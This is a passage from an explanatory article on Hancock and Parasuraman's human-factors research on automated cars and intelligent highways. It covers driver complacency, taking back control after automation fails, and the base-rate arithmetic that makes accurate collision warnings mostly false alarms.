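# Peter Hancock and Raja Parasuraman on Driver Safety in Automated Vehicles and Highways

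## The 1992 paper and its case for designing around the driver

Peter Hancock and Raja Parasuraman, psychologists who studied how people work with machines, wrote several papers in the 1990s about cars and roads that would take over part of the driving. Their discipline, human factors (or ergonomics), applies knowledge about human abilities to the design of equipment. Aviation had already automated much of the pilot's work, and they thought road engineers could learn from what happened there. They warned that drivers might stop attending to the road, depend too much on automation that usually works, and ignore alarms that are usually false. Many cars now steer and hold their speed while leaving the driver to keep watch, so those warnings can now be checked against events.

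Parasuraman started out as an electrical engineer at Imperial College London, then moved to psychology and wrote a doctoral thesis on vigilance, or sustained attention to rare signals. In *Fellow Profile*, a short memoir for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he traced much of his early work on automation to conversations with Earl Wiener, who was studying automated cockpits and visited him in Los Angeles in 1980 during a sabbatical at NASA. NASA grants followed, and Parasuraman named Hancock among the researchers whose meetings and workshops strengthened his interest.

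Hancock earned a master's degree in human biology at Loughborough and a doctorate in human performance at the University of Illinois, according to his curriculum vitae (Hancock, 2016). His publication list includes articles he had co-written by 1988 on "hybrid" production systems and on mental workload, which is how much of a person's limited attention a task demands. Both subjects came up again in the work on cars.

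### What intelligent highways promised

Intelligent vehicle-highway systems (IVHS) was the early-1990s American name for using sensors, communications and computers in cars and roads to improve traffic flow and safety. Bishop, Mast and Peters (1992), in *Developments in Cooperative Intelligent Vehicle-Highway Systems and Human Factors Implications*, described a major US Department of Transportation initiative with five components: traffic management, traveller information, commercial vehicles, vehicle control and public transport. Private motorists would notice traveller information and vehicle control most. Traveller information meant navigation aids and live congestion reports. Vehicle control ranged from collision warnings to the automated highway, a road or lane on which equipped vehicles steer, brake and accelerate themselves.

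Merat and Lee (2012) recalled in *Preface to the Special Section on Human Factors and Automation in Vehicles* that most North American research in the 1990s focused on dedicated highways of that kind, while European researchers moved towards vehicles that could use existing roads. Popular accounts went further than the engineers. A 1989 magazine piece imagined cars travelling nose to bumper along a guide track while the driver watched a video or slept.

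Hancock, Dewing and Parasuraman (1993) opened *A Driver-Centered System Architecture for Intelligent-Vehicle Highway Systems* by citing congestion in virtually every large metropolitan area and projections of one traffic death per minute worldwide by the turn of the century, or about 525,000 a year. They called technological innovation "one potential solution".

### The argument from aviation

The paper at the centre of this work is Hancock and Parasuraman (1992), in *Human Factors and Safety in The Design of Intelligent Vehicle-Highway Systems*, an 18-page article in the *Journal of Safety Research*. It had forerunners. Hancock and several colleagues had published a newsletter article on IVHS safety in 1991, and Hancock and Caird (1992), in *Intelligent Vehicle Highway Systems*, followed it up in a two-part bulletin article with the subtitle "Problems and Promises". (Wiener and his co-author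 Curry had called their 1980 report on flight-deck automation "Promises and Problems". The echo may or may not have been deliberate.)

In the 1992 abstract, Hancock and Parasuraman wrote that traffic was growing in volume and density across the world. Engineers had proposed IVHS in response, which would use advanced sensing, communication, computing and control. Aviation and air traffic control already used similar technologies, and human factors researchers had learned from those fields how people cope with them. Hancock and Parasuraman argued that road designers should apply those lessons "proactively rather than retroactively", before the systems existed. They expected IVHS to both relieve congestion and improve safety if designers resolved the human problems.

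The word "retroactively" reflects aviation's history of discovering such problems in aircraft already in service. Stanton and Marsden recounted some of that history a few years later in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, their own application of aviation's experience to cars. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 flew into the Florida Everglades after its autopilot accidentally disconnected. The crew were busy diagnosing a minor malfunction and noticed neither the disconnection nor the descent in time. In another case, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 masked a developing loss of control after an engine lost power, and the aircraft fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before the crew recovered it. Good equipment also caused problems. Engineers had meant altitude alerts as a backup for a crew that missed a step, but crews gradually came to rely on the alerts to catch their mistakes.

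Applying lessons from aviation to cars is open to challenge, though. According to the abstract, aviation and IVHS share technology, but that doesn't mean the people or their tasks are similar. The people differ a good deal. Airlines select their pilots and continue to train them, while motorists pass one test, usually when young, that doesn't cover supervising a machine.

Drivers also have less time than pilots. Norman wrote in *Essays & Articles* that airline pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and at cruising altitude, five or six miles up, they usually have those minutes. A driver may have only a fraction of a second. A car at 60 miles per hour covers about 90 feet every second, so it travels about 900 feet in the ten seconds that Norman gave as the minimum for a driver to notice and understand a problem.

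Merat and Lee reached a similar view from the research side. They accepted that knowledge about people and automated vehicles came largely from aviation and process control, and that the lessons were valuable, but they judged driving "substantially different" and potentially more vulnerable when designers neglect the operator. Their main reason was that drivers may need to intervene within milliseconds but can take seconds to regain control. Drivers are most likely to rely fully on automation on highways, where they would also have to regain control fastest. Their judgement appeared in an editorial introducing ten papers, most about single aids such as adaptive cruise control, so it is better evidence of expert opinion than of how drivers behave in highly automated cars.

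The difference mostly strengthens the 1992 warning. If trained professionals with minutes to respond lose track of their automation, there is little reason to expect amateurs with seconds to respond to do better. Other differences weaken the warning, since a driver can see most hazards directly through the windscreen, and a car whose automation fails can often slow down and stop, which an aircraft cannot do.

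The analogy is less useful for choosing remedies. Researchers found that pilots were often confused about how their automation worked and let their attention drift while using it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers*, those findings led to better training, which presented automation as a complement to active flying, not a replacement for it. An airline can require its pilots to retrain, but a carmaker can't require this of its customers, so more of the solution has to come from the design of the car.

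Stanton and Marsden also saw a difference between aircraft and cars in the reason for automating. They treated automation as an operational necessity in aviation, but found little evidence that drivers come near the limit of their capacity except in unusual circumstances, which makes automation in a car closer to an optional extra. Taking work away from a driver who isn't overloaded may gain very little, and it has drawbacks.

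### The five issues

Hancock and Parasuraman began their list of design issues with those costs. They wrote of the "optimization" of driver workload in highly automated "hybrid" systems, which is different from minimising it, because too little work can harm performance as well as too much. "Hybrid" most likely means a system in which person and machine share the job, as in Hancock's earlier article on production systems.

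Aviation shows that sharing work with automation can leave people with too little to do or too much. In Stanton and Marsden's review, automating routine cruising flight made crews bored, while automating take-off and landing gave them more information to process when they were already busy. In a driving example (not from the paper), a car could drive itself for an hour on an empty motorway, then return control at a wet, crowded junction just as the navigation system prompts the driver to choose a route. The driver's workload would jump from almost nothing to more than ordinary driving would have demanded, even though the average for the trip would look acceptable. Experiments on monitoring and takeover can test how well drivers cope with that moment.

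The paper's next topic was in-vehicle navigation aids and "the resolution of display conflicts". A navigation screen might direct the driver into the right-hand lane while a light in the mirror warns of a car already there. Both devices are working correctly, but the driver has to choose between them at speed. Federal highway officials later warned in *Driver Information Systems* that uncoordinated technologies could produce "excessive, competing, or contradictory messages" and overwhelm the driver. Displays can also compete with the road for the driver's attention. In *Intelligent Vehicle Highway Systems*, Owens, Helmers and Sivak (1992) considered infrared video that would reveal pedestrians at night, and pointed out that a driver watching a dashboard monitor must neglect the view ahead. Hancock had some direct experience of navigation aids. In *Getting There From Here With Travtek*, Andre,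 Hancock and Smith (1993) described their time in a General Motors trial of an advanced navigation system.

The paper then discussed individual and group differences in driver behaviour and what they imply for training and licensing. Suppose a driver in her late seventies, whose reactions have slowed, buys a car that keeps its lane and brakes by itself. She is safer on most days, but when the system loses the lane markings, she needs longer than a younger driver to take over. Her licence is evidence only that she once drove an ordinary car well enough. Merat and Lee described the irony that novices, tired drivers and older people with cognitive impairment may gain most from automation and also be the most vulnerable when it fails. Temperament may matter as well as ability. In one of the studies they introduced, Xiong and colleagues sorted drivers into three groups by their propensity for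 risk, and argued that personality, education and experience with similar systems strongly influence how people adapt to adaptive cruise control. Progress on training has been slow. Casner and Hutchins, in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), were still working towards minimum standards for drivers of partially automated cars 27 years after the 1992 paper raised the matter.

The next item, "Evolution and integration", concerns the gradual arrival of these technologies. The abstract covers both near-term and long-term systems, and for years cars would carry a mixture. For example, a car's speed control might switch off when the driver touches the brake, while its steering control, added by a different team two years later, stays on. The driver brakes, believes both are off, and starts steering against the system. Stanton and Marsden called this a mode error, in which the driver believes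 the system is in one mode when it is in another. Merat and Lee cited aircraft research in which piecemeal automation confused even trained pilots, and urged designers to plan the whole system instead of adding new functions to old ones. Manufacturers that sell one feature at a time have a commercial incentive to keep adding functions piecemeal.

Last on the list was traffic management, together with "the regulation of driver trust". The two are connected because a traffic control centre needs drivers to trust its advice, but not to follow it all at once. For example, a centre might advise everyone on a jammed motorway to leave at the next exit. If all of them obey, the side road jams. If they remember that jam, they ignore the next message, which may be a good one. Designers should therefore keep drivers' trust in proportion to how well the system performs. Trust can also fail inside a single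 car, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) later addressed false alarms.

### Starting from the driver

Because a list of issues does not tell an engineer what to build, the 1993 article, written with Dewing, presented a system architecture, meaning an overall plan for how the parts of IVHS fit together. The article won the inaugural best-article award of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. The architecture started from drivers. Hancock and colleagues assumed that the "timely, effective, and safe" completion of the system depends on attention to the capabilities and actions of individual drivers, because drivers make up most of its users. With the word "timely", they were claiming that driver-centred design would produce a working system sooner, as well as a safer one.

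Driver-centred design starts from what drivers can and will do rather than what engineers can automate. Owens and colleagues, who cited the 1992 paper among the growing concerns about IVHS, illustrated the difference with unsafe lane changes. The underlying problem is that the driver can't see behind the car properly, and mirrors with several curvatures, already in use on some European cars, fix that directly and cheaply. An engineer with a new sensor might instead propose a laser-radar alarm, which would not identify the hazard or indicate whether to brake, accelerate or swerve.

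The same approach can also mean adding electronics. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 20% increase in speed, from 100 to 120 kilometres per hour, raises the energy by 44%. Drivers cannot perceive this. Helmers, one of the three, proposed replacing the speedometer with an energy meter. It would read 1 at 48 kilometres per hour, the speed of a standard survivable frontal crash test, and 4 at 96. Nobody had tested it at the time.

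Removing the driver is the obvious alternative, but automation would have to match drivers' safety record in every situation it took on, or else hand the hard situations back to a driver who was out of practice. Counts of errors in accidents don't capture that record, because they leave out the accidents that drivers avoid. Stanton and Marsden quoted a figure from a television programme that 95% of British car accidents involve driver error, and they matched 27 common errors, from taking the wrong exit to missing a pedestrian, with devices that might prevent each one. Owens and colleagues, however, calculated from American statistics that a person driving 20,000 kilometres a year could expect to go 102 years before a disabling-injury accident and 3,738 years before a fatal one. As long as automation can't match that record, the driver stays in the system and the design has to suit the driver.

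Hancock and Parasuraman therefore preferred to design for the driver first and then fit the automation around the driver. They did not oppose automation itself, since the 1992 list begins with highly automated systems. Stanton and Marsden offered a version that an engineer could apply function by function. In their "co-operative automation", the machine steers or brakes if the driver does not, and the driver can override it. They thought this would probably suit most driving tasks better than full automation.

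Hancock and Parasuraman returned to the subject with Byrne in *Driver-centered issues in advanced automation for motor vehicles* (1996), a 28-page chapter in a book on automation and human performance that Parasuraman co-edited. The title still mentions the driver but no longer mentions the highway. The chapter also placed cars within a general literature on automation, whereas the 1992 paper had to borrow from aviation.

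By then official thinking was moving the same way. Later in the 1990s the US Department of Transportation began the programme that *The Intelligent Vehicle Initiative* describes, in response to a White House council's call for "human-centered" transportation. The programme's backers wanted vehicles that took full account of drivers' requirements, capabilities and limitations, and insisted that driver-centred design meant more than "knobs and dials". Officials used language similar to Hancock and Parasuraman's but may not have taken the idea from them, since Owens and others had been pressing it since 1992.

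## Why drivers stop monitoring and recover poorly when automation fails

The case for designing around the driver depends on the prediction that if a car drives itself well, its driver will gradually stop watching it and then cope badly when it fails.

When a driver joins an automated lane and lets go of the wheel, the driver's job becomes watching for a failure that may not come for months. With each uneventful trip, the driver trusts the car more and looks up less often. If a sensor then misses a van cutting in, the driver has only a second or two to notice that the car isn't slowing, understand that it won't, and brake.

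Dick de Waard and Karel Brookhuis, traffic psychologists at the University of Groningen, cited simulations by Levitan and North in a review chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998, conference proceedings). The simulations modeled an automated-highway vehicle whose control actuators (the devices that move the steering and brakes) had failed. In most cases the driver had less time to act than an alert person's minimum reaction time. Vigilance can't help in those cases, so the psychology of monitoring matters only for failures that leave the driver a few seconds.

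Researchers give three explanations for why drivers waste those seconds. A complacent driver assumes that the automation is coping and doesn't check. Another driver has lost situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. This driver may well be looking at the road but is no longer following what is happening on it. A tired or bored driver has little attention left to give, because supervising automation resembles a vigilance task, in which people watch for long periods and rarely act. All three drivers might look the same after a crash, but they need different help. For example, learning how reliable the car really is might change what a complacent driver does, but it wouldn't help an exhausted one.

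### The complacency experiments

The term "complacency" was first applied to pilots. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Investigators can only guess at this attitude after an incident. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) instead looked for its effects on performance.

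Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at a high or low level. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

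An earlier report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), details what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants, all adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, each shown by a pointer drifting off centre on one of four gauges. The high-reliability routine detected 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the person, while the low-reliability routine detected nine (56.25%) and left seven. The experimenters warned everyone that the routine was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on tracking and fuel.

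After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. The detection rate stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability, although both groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never reached the other group's level.

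Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no difference. People monitored the automation about as badly when it always caught 56% of malfunctions as when it always caught 87.5%. Trust earned through good performance doesn't easily explain this neglect, since a routine that misses seven faults in 16 hasn't earned much trust. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a fixed view that people form when they first encounter a device and keep if it goes on behaving the same way. Automation that varies keeps people from forming such a view. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been much more reliable, at 99% or above, but they didn't test that range, which is the one that matters for cars.

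The constant-reliability group apparently had attention to spare and didn't use it on the gauges. Both groups had the same instructions, and the people who caught more malfunctions did no worse at tracking or fuel management. This weighs against the objection that the participants weren't complacent and were sensibly putting their effort where the experimenters had told them to, although a malfunction that nobody caught did clear after ten seconds.

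Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. This limits how far the earlier finding applies, because a driver in an automated car may have no other task, at least until they get a phone call. But the participants had at least two failures to detect every ten minutes, while a motorist might go months without one.

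### From a careless attitude to divided attention

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people use automation and called over-reliance "misuse". They said that it can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state all affect how well people monitor. They contrasted misuse with "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause, and with "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

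Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers' abuse of automation can promote operators' misuse of it. For example, a designer who gives the driver nothing to do except watch a small dashboard light is partly responsible for the driver's inattention. Their definitions apply to any machine, and De Waard and Brookhuis applied the idea to driving. They considered over-reliance a major risk of new in-car technology and treated it as the same thing as complacency.

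Some of their evidence for this is weak. In a simulator study, a system warned drivers when they broke speed limits or other traffic rules. After the experimenters switched it off, drivers aged 60 to 75 kept committing fewer violations, while drivers aged 30 to 45 went back to their old habits. De Waard and Brookhuis thought older drivers were prone to depend on such a system, but the older drivers seem to have learned from it, since they kept to the rules better even without it.

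In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the existing experiments and shifted the explanation of complacency from operators' attitudes to their attention. They argued that complacency arises when operators handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also connected complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid uncritically. Researchers had usually studied the two separately.

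The revision better explains the 1993 results, including why people who had only the gauges to watch performed well. It also implies that monitoring should suffer most when the driver has found something else to do, and that a warning against trusting the car too much may not help if the other activity still draws attention away. The older research on vigilance and fatigue better covers the case of an idle driver on an empty road.

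### Recovering control in a simulator

Paula Desmond, Hancock and J. L. Monette studied what happens when a car's automation fails. In the first of their two experiments, 40 drivers each made two 40-minute drives in a simulator at the University of Minnesota. They drove manually in one, and in the other they kept their hands off the wheel while the automation controlled speed and steering.

During the manual drive, a gust of wind pushed the car towards the right-hand edge of its lane three times. During the automated drive, the automation failed three times, and each time the car veered towards the same edge by the same amount. The driver then steered for three minutes until the automation came back. The main measure was heading error, the average angle between the car's direction and the road's.

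Drivers' recovery was impaired in the first 20 seconds, when heading error was greater after automation failures than after gusts (t(39) = 5.07, p < .001). The drivers knew that failures might occur, so ignorance of that possibility doesn't explain their slow recovery.

Fatigue doesn't explain it well either. Drivers answered questionnaires before and after each drive, and both drives left them more tense and bored, and less energetic and motivated. The manual drive caused more physical fatigue than the automated one, so if tiredness alone were responsible, drivers should have recovered at least as badly from the gusts. The questionnaires do suggest, though, that automation doesn't spare drivers the strain of a monotonous journey.

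Part of the delay might have been the time it took to reach for the wheel, so in the second experiment, 11 drivers kept their hands on it throughout the automated drive. Desmond and colleagues measured heading error in five-second steps for 30 seconds after each event, and the error was again greater after automation failures.

Having drivers keep their hands on the wheel may be a poor way to keep them involved, though. Researchers often say that automation puts the driver "out of the loop", but Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014) pointed out in *Engaging with highly automated driving* that researchers had not agreed on what the loop is. It could mean attention to the driving task, physical control of the vehicle, or both. Drivers who rest their hands on the wheel while the automation steers are not controlling the car, and nothing makes them pay attention to the road.

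Eleven drivers is a small sample, and the experiment didn't directly compare hands-on with hands-off drivers, so holding the wheel may have reduced the deficit without removing it. The comparison between a failure and a gust is also imperfect, because a driver who meets a gust knows they are steering and is already making small corrections, while a driver whose automation fails first has to realize that they must take over. The experimenters arguably wanted to capture this difference, but their design can't separate lost situation awareness from surprise at an unfamiliar event.

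Drivers can also do badly when nothing has failed and they know when they will take over. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995) reported on 60 drivers who travelled in a simulated string of automated cars. They received 60 seconds' notice of their exit, then had to steer out into ordinary traffic. Younger drivers collided in 1.4% of cases. Among older drivers, 5.6% of cases involved an incursion, in which a front wheel crossed the lane line but the driver didn't complete the lane change. The same people had made identical lane changes during practice with no collisions or incursions.

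Complacency about a possible failure can hardly explain that. Speed probably contributed, because drivers who had travelled at 95 miles per hour under automation left the lane at about 70, where the limit was 55. Taking over a moving car evidently impairs driving in itself, and a sudden failure impairs it further.

### What drivers did in emergencies

De Waard and colleagues staged an unannounced failure on a simulated automated highway. The car was steering itself and automatically keeping its distance from the traffic ahead when a vehicle merged extremely close in front and the car's sensor failed to detect it. No alarm sounded, and the only signs of the failure were that a dashboard light went out and the car didn't slow down. Drivers could take over only by pressing the brake.

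Half of the drivers did not respond at all, and another 14% responded very late. Their heart rates changed when the emergency occurred, in a pattern that de Waard and Brookhuis interpreted as surprise rather than startle. Many said afterwards that they were surprised the system didn't react. It seems they had seen the other vehicle and were waiting for their own car to deal with it. This is better evidence of over-reliance than a slow reaction time, which could equally come from a driver who wasn't looking.

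The exact percentages deserve less weight. The study had 20 participants, and 14% of 20 is not a whole number, so the emergency figures probably come from a smaller group (seven and two out of 14 would fit). The failure was also very hard to notice. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) responded to published criticism of the study in *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, discussing the use of a simulator and drivers' ability to reclaim control when the automation hasn't detected the event. Drivers might react faster on a real road, where waiting too long could injure them.

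Drivers who still had part of the driving to do may have coped better. De Waard and Brookhuis cited an experiment by Stanton and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed while the driver was steering, and eight of 12 drivers braked or steered effectively. The two failures were different and both groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that steering keeps a driver ready.

With an alarm, automation no longer fails silently, but drivers can come to rely on the alarm too. Merat and Jamson, in *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?* (2009), noted that many assumptions about automated driving came from work on pilots, and cited Hancock and Parasuraman's 1992 paper for this. They tested drivers directly in their simulator at Leeds, where 39 people drove one stretch of urban road manually and another with automation that kept the car in its lane at 40 miles per hour,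 two seconds behind the car in front. At certain points the car in front braked harder than the automation could handle, and an alarm warned of a collision. Each time, the cause of the braking was visible about three seconds before the lead car's brake lights came on, so an attentive driver could anticipate it.

People braked on average 0.40 seconds after the lead car did in manual driving, and 1.90 seconds after it with automation. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds, unless the automation has already begun to slow it. Of the 39 drivers, 37 braked only after the alarm when a vehicle pulled out of a side road ahead of the lead car, and 20 braked only after the alarm when traffic lights turned red.

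The difference between those two events suggests that drivers hadn't lost all awareness of the road, since about half of them still responded to a red light without prompting. But Merat and Jamson couldn't say why most people waited for the alarm in the harder cases. Drivers may have deliberately waited because they trusted the system, or too little work may have dulled their attention until the alarm restored it. Waiting would not have been unreasonable, since the alarm always sounded. Only three of 38 drivers thought the system helped them react more quickly to danger, yet just over half thought they drove better with it.

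### Returning control from time to time

If long stretches of automation cause poor monitoring, designers could break them up. In adaptive task allocation, the system gives a task back to the person for a while and then takes it over again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation where people tracked a target and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges. One group took the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three sessions. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took them back. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation.

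In a separate experiment in the 1992 Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between manual and automated work in ten-minute blocks, and found no loss of performance when they returned to manual control. This does not necessarily conflict with the poor recovery in the Minnesota simulator, or remove the worry about this remedy, because the tracking score was an average over ten minutes. That could easily hide a deficit lasting 20 seconds, and the first few seconds matter more on a motorway than when watching fuel gauges. The participants were also changing over on a schedule and not after a failure.

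De Waard and Brookhuis considered applying the remedy to an automated highway, where the operator could limit each car's time in the automated lane, then require a few minutes of manual driving before letting it back in. They saw that cars weaving in and out would reduce the flow of traffic that the lane was supposed to increase. The Federal Highway Administration results suggest a safety problem too, since every additional exit is another chance for a collision.

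Drivers might not accept having to leave the automated lane to drive by hand. Pilots worry about losing their flying skills and think it important to fly part of every trip by hand, but a motorist who joined the automated lane to avoid driving may see no reason to start again while everything is going well. A car could instead return steering and braking to the driver while staying in the lane, but the plans for automated highways included gaps of a quarter of a second between cars, which is less time than a person needs to react.

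## Why accurate collision warnings can still be mostly false

By the late 1990s, several collision warnings for ordinary cars were already on the market to alert drivers who had stopped watching the road. Delco Electronics' Forewarn, for example, used microwave sensors to measure the position and relative speed of objects ahead of and behind the car. It could warn the driver with an icon on a head-up display, a sound or a pulse of the brakes. Rear-end collisions made up about a quarter of the accidents reported to American police, and inattention was one of the leading causes.

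In their 1997 paper on collision-warning systems, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that radars had become cheap and reliable, and that engineers had accurate algorithms for detecting particular types of crash. But because collisions are rare, even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms, and experience with other technologies showed that drivers dislike those. Parasuraman and Hancock set out the calculation step by step in a 1998 conference paper, printed in Scerbo and Mouloua's proceedings.

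### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Each time a warning system checks the traffic ahead, either a collision is impending (it will happen unless the driver acts) or the situation is harmless. The hit rate is the share of impending collisions that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger it. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ enormously.

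No sensor separates the two kinds of situation perfectly, because a car that is slowing to turn off can look much like one that is about to block the road. Suppose the system combines its readings into a single danger score. Harmless situations usually score low and impending collisions high, but some scores could come from either. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to analyse decisions of this kind, commonly treats the two sets of scores as bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

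d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Better sensors increase d′. The decision threshold is the lowest score that sets off the alarm, and the designer can set it at any level. Raising it reduces both false alarms and hits.

Parasuraman and Hancock expressed the threshold as β, the height of the collision curve at the threshold score divided by the height of the harmless curve there. In their main example, d′ is 5 and the designer allows a false-alarm rate of 0.5% (z = −2.58). The hit rate is then 99.23% (z = 2.42), and β is 1.47. A score at the threshold is therefore only about one and a half times as likely in an impending collision as in a harmless situation, which is weak evidence of a collision when harmless situations are a thousand times more common.

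### Counting the alarms

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a collision really is impending once the alarm has sounded, which is the posterior probability of the alarm. If p is the base rate (the share of all situations that are impending collisions), H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is true = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose the system checks a million situations and the base rate is 0.001. A collision is impending in 1,000 of them, and the alarm sounds for 992. The other 999,000 are harmless, but 0.5% of them set off the alarm, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,987 alarms, 992 are true, or about one in six.

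At a base rate of 0.0001, only 100 of the million situations are impending collisions. The system detects 99 of them but also produces about 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 50 is true. Parasuraman and Hancock also considered lowering the threshold until the hit rate reaches 99.9%. The false-alarm rate then rises to nearly 3%, and by their calculation only one alarm in 286 is true.

They took a more realistic base rate from a 1993 conference paper by Farber and Paley, who had used detectors buried in Interstate 40 at Albuquerque, New Mexico, to record the speeds and spacing of 35,689 pairs of vehicles. Farber and Paley ran repeated random simulations with these data and estimated that, without collision warnings, there would be 173 crashes for every million times a lead vehicle stopped, a base rate of 0.000173.

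Parasuraman and Hancock wrote that one in three alarms from a system with a d′ of 5 would be true. This is correct only for a much stricter threshold than the one in their main example. At that example's false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the system would produce 172 true alarms and 4,999 false ones, so about one in 30 would be true. Reaching one in three requires cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.033%, which lowers the hit rate to about 94%. Even with their "extraordinarily sensitive" system, which has a d′ of 7.4, a hit rate of 99.99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about one in three alarms would be false.

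The base rate is much less certain than these calculations might suggest. An impending collision is one that would happen if the driver did nothing, but the drivers at Albuquerque were avoiding one another as usual. Parasuraman and Hancock acknowledged that drivers' responses had filtered the data, that the true base rate was unknown, and that 173 per million was only a first approximation.

If drivers avoid 99 of every 100 impending collisions, the true base rate is 100 times higher, and about 78% of the alarms would be true even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But the driver would already be dealing with most of those situations and might find the alarm annoying. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished false alarms, which correspond to no threat and which the driver can't interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which sound when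 the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver doesn't. A higher base rate would turn many of the false alarms in the calculation into true ones, but a lot of these would be unnecessary, so the alarm would be correct more often without being much more useful to an attentive driver.

### Choosing a threshold that makes most alarms true

Limiting the false-alarm rate is therefore only the first step in Parasuraman and Hancock's design procedure. The designer must also measure the base rate, decide what share of alarms should be true, and raise the threshold until the system achieves that share.

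They calculated a minimum β of 181.1 for a d′ of 5, a base rate of 0.001 and a requirement that 80% of alarms be true. Solving their equations directly gives about 148, but the hit rate is about 93% either way. The table compares this stricter threshold with the others, using the same d′ and a million situations for each.

| Impending collisions | False-alarm rate | Detected | Missed | False alarms | True alarms |
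|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 992 | 8 | 4,995 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 173 | 0.5% | 172 | 1 | 4,999 | 1 in 30 |
| 173 | 0.033% | 163 | 10 | 330 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.023% | 933 | 67 | 230 | 4 in 5 |

With 1,000 impending collisions, the stricter threshold removes more than 4,700 false alarms, but the system misses 67 collisions instead of eight, or roughly 80 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. This is probably a good tradeoff if the driver is watching the road and would notice most of the missed hazards anyway. It's a worse one if the driver has come to rely on the alarm, and an alarm that is usually right encourages that reliance.

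A stricter threshold can also delay the warning. In the MIT master's thesis *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones explained that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, since the hazard may disappear by itself. Many systems also let drivers set the warning distance, which can override the designer's choice.

The figures for the strictest thresholds are less certain because they assume that danger scores follow a bell curve even at its far edge, where only about one harmless situation in 4,000 sets off the alarm. Real sensor errors may not follow that curve. The basic problem doesn't depend on this assumption, since Bayes' theorem applies to whatever hit and false-alarm rates engineers measure.

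### From false alarms to ignored alarms

A driver who repeatedly looks up at an alarm and sees nothing wrong may start to look up more slowly, and may eventually ignore the alarm or turn the system off. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse. Parasuraman and Hancock noted that excessive false alarms were common in aviation and nuclear power plants, and that people often silenced an alarm before checking whether it was false. As evidence that false alarms also slow people down, they cited *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), a laboratory study of how the share of true warnings affects response time.

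Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, tested the idea with 70 people in a driving simulator, using collision alarms that were 50%, 75% or 100% reliable. In the first experiment the alarms came from the car's console, and in the second, with the same participants, they were spatially generated. In both experiments, people responded to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable. However, drivers still failed to avoid collisions after reliable alarms, so making every alarm true isn't enough to prevent collisions.

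Even the least reliable alarm in those experiments was true half the time, while the calculations predict alarms that are true only one time in six or one in 50. The results support the direction of the argument, but they don't show how drivers would treat alarms that unreliable. A simulator session is also much shorter than the months over which a car owner forms an opinion of an alarm.

Parasuraman and Hancock thought it clear that more than half of alarms should be true if people are to attend to them. That may be too demanding. If a driver responds to an alarm only by looking up, a false alarm takes about a second of attention, while ignoring a true one could be fatal. A sensible driver might well keep looking up even if only one alarm in ten is true. The argument for a higher figure is much stronger if drivers respond by braking or swerving without looking first.

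### What the crash data show

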